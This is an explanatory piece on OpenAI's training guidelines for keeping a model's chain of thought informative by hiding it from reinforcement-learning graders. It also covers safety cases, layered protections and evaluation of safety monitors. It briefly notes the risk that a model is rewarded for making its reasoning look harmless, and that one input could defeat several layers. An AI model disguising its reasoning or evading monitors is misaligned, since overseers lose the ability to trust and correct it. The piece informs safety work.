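OpenAI's training guidelines, published on 29 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, are meant to keep a model's chain of thought, its step-by-step reasoning, informative. They advise hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that score the model's work during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A grader that cannot see the reasoning cannot reward a model for making it look harmless. Rewards for actions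 and final answers still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because they change the same weights that produce it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats such cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company describes using several layers of protection so that it depends less on any single one. It also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before release. A safety case that counted each layer as independent would need evidence that no single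 input or change in training could defeat several of them together.
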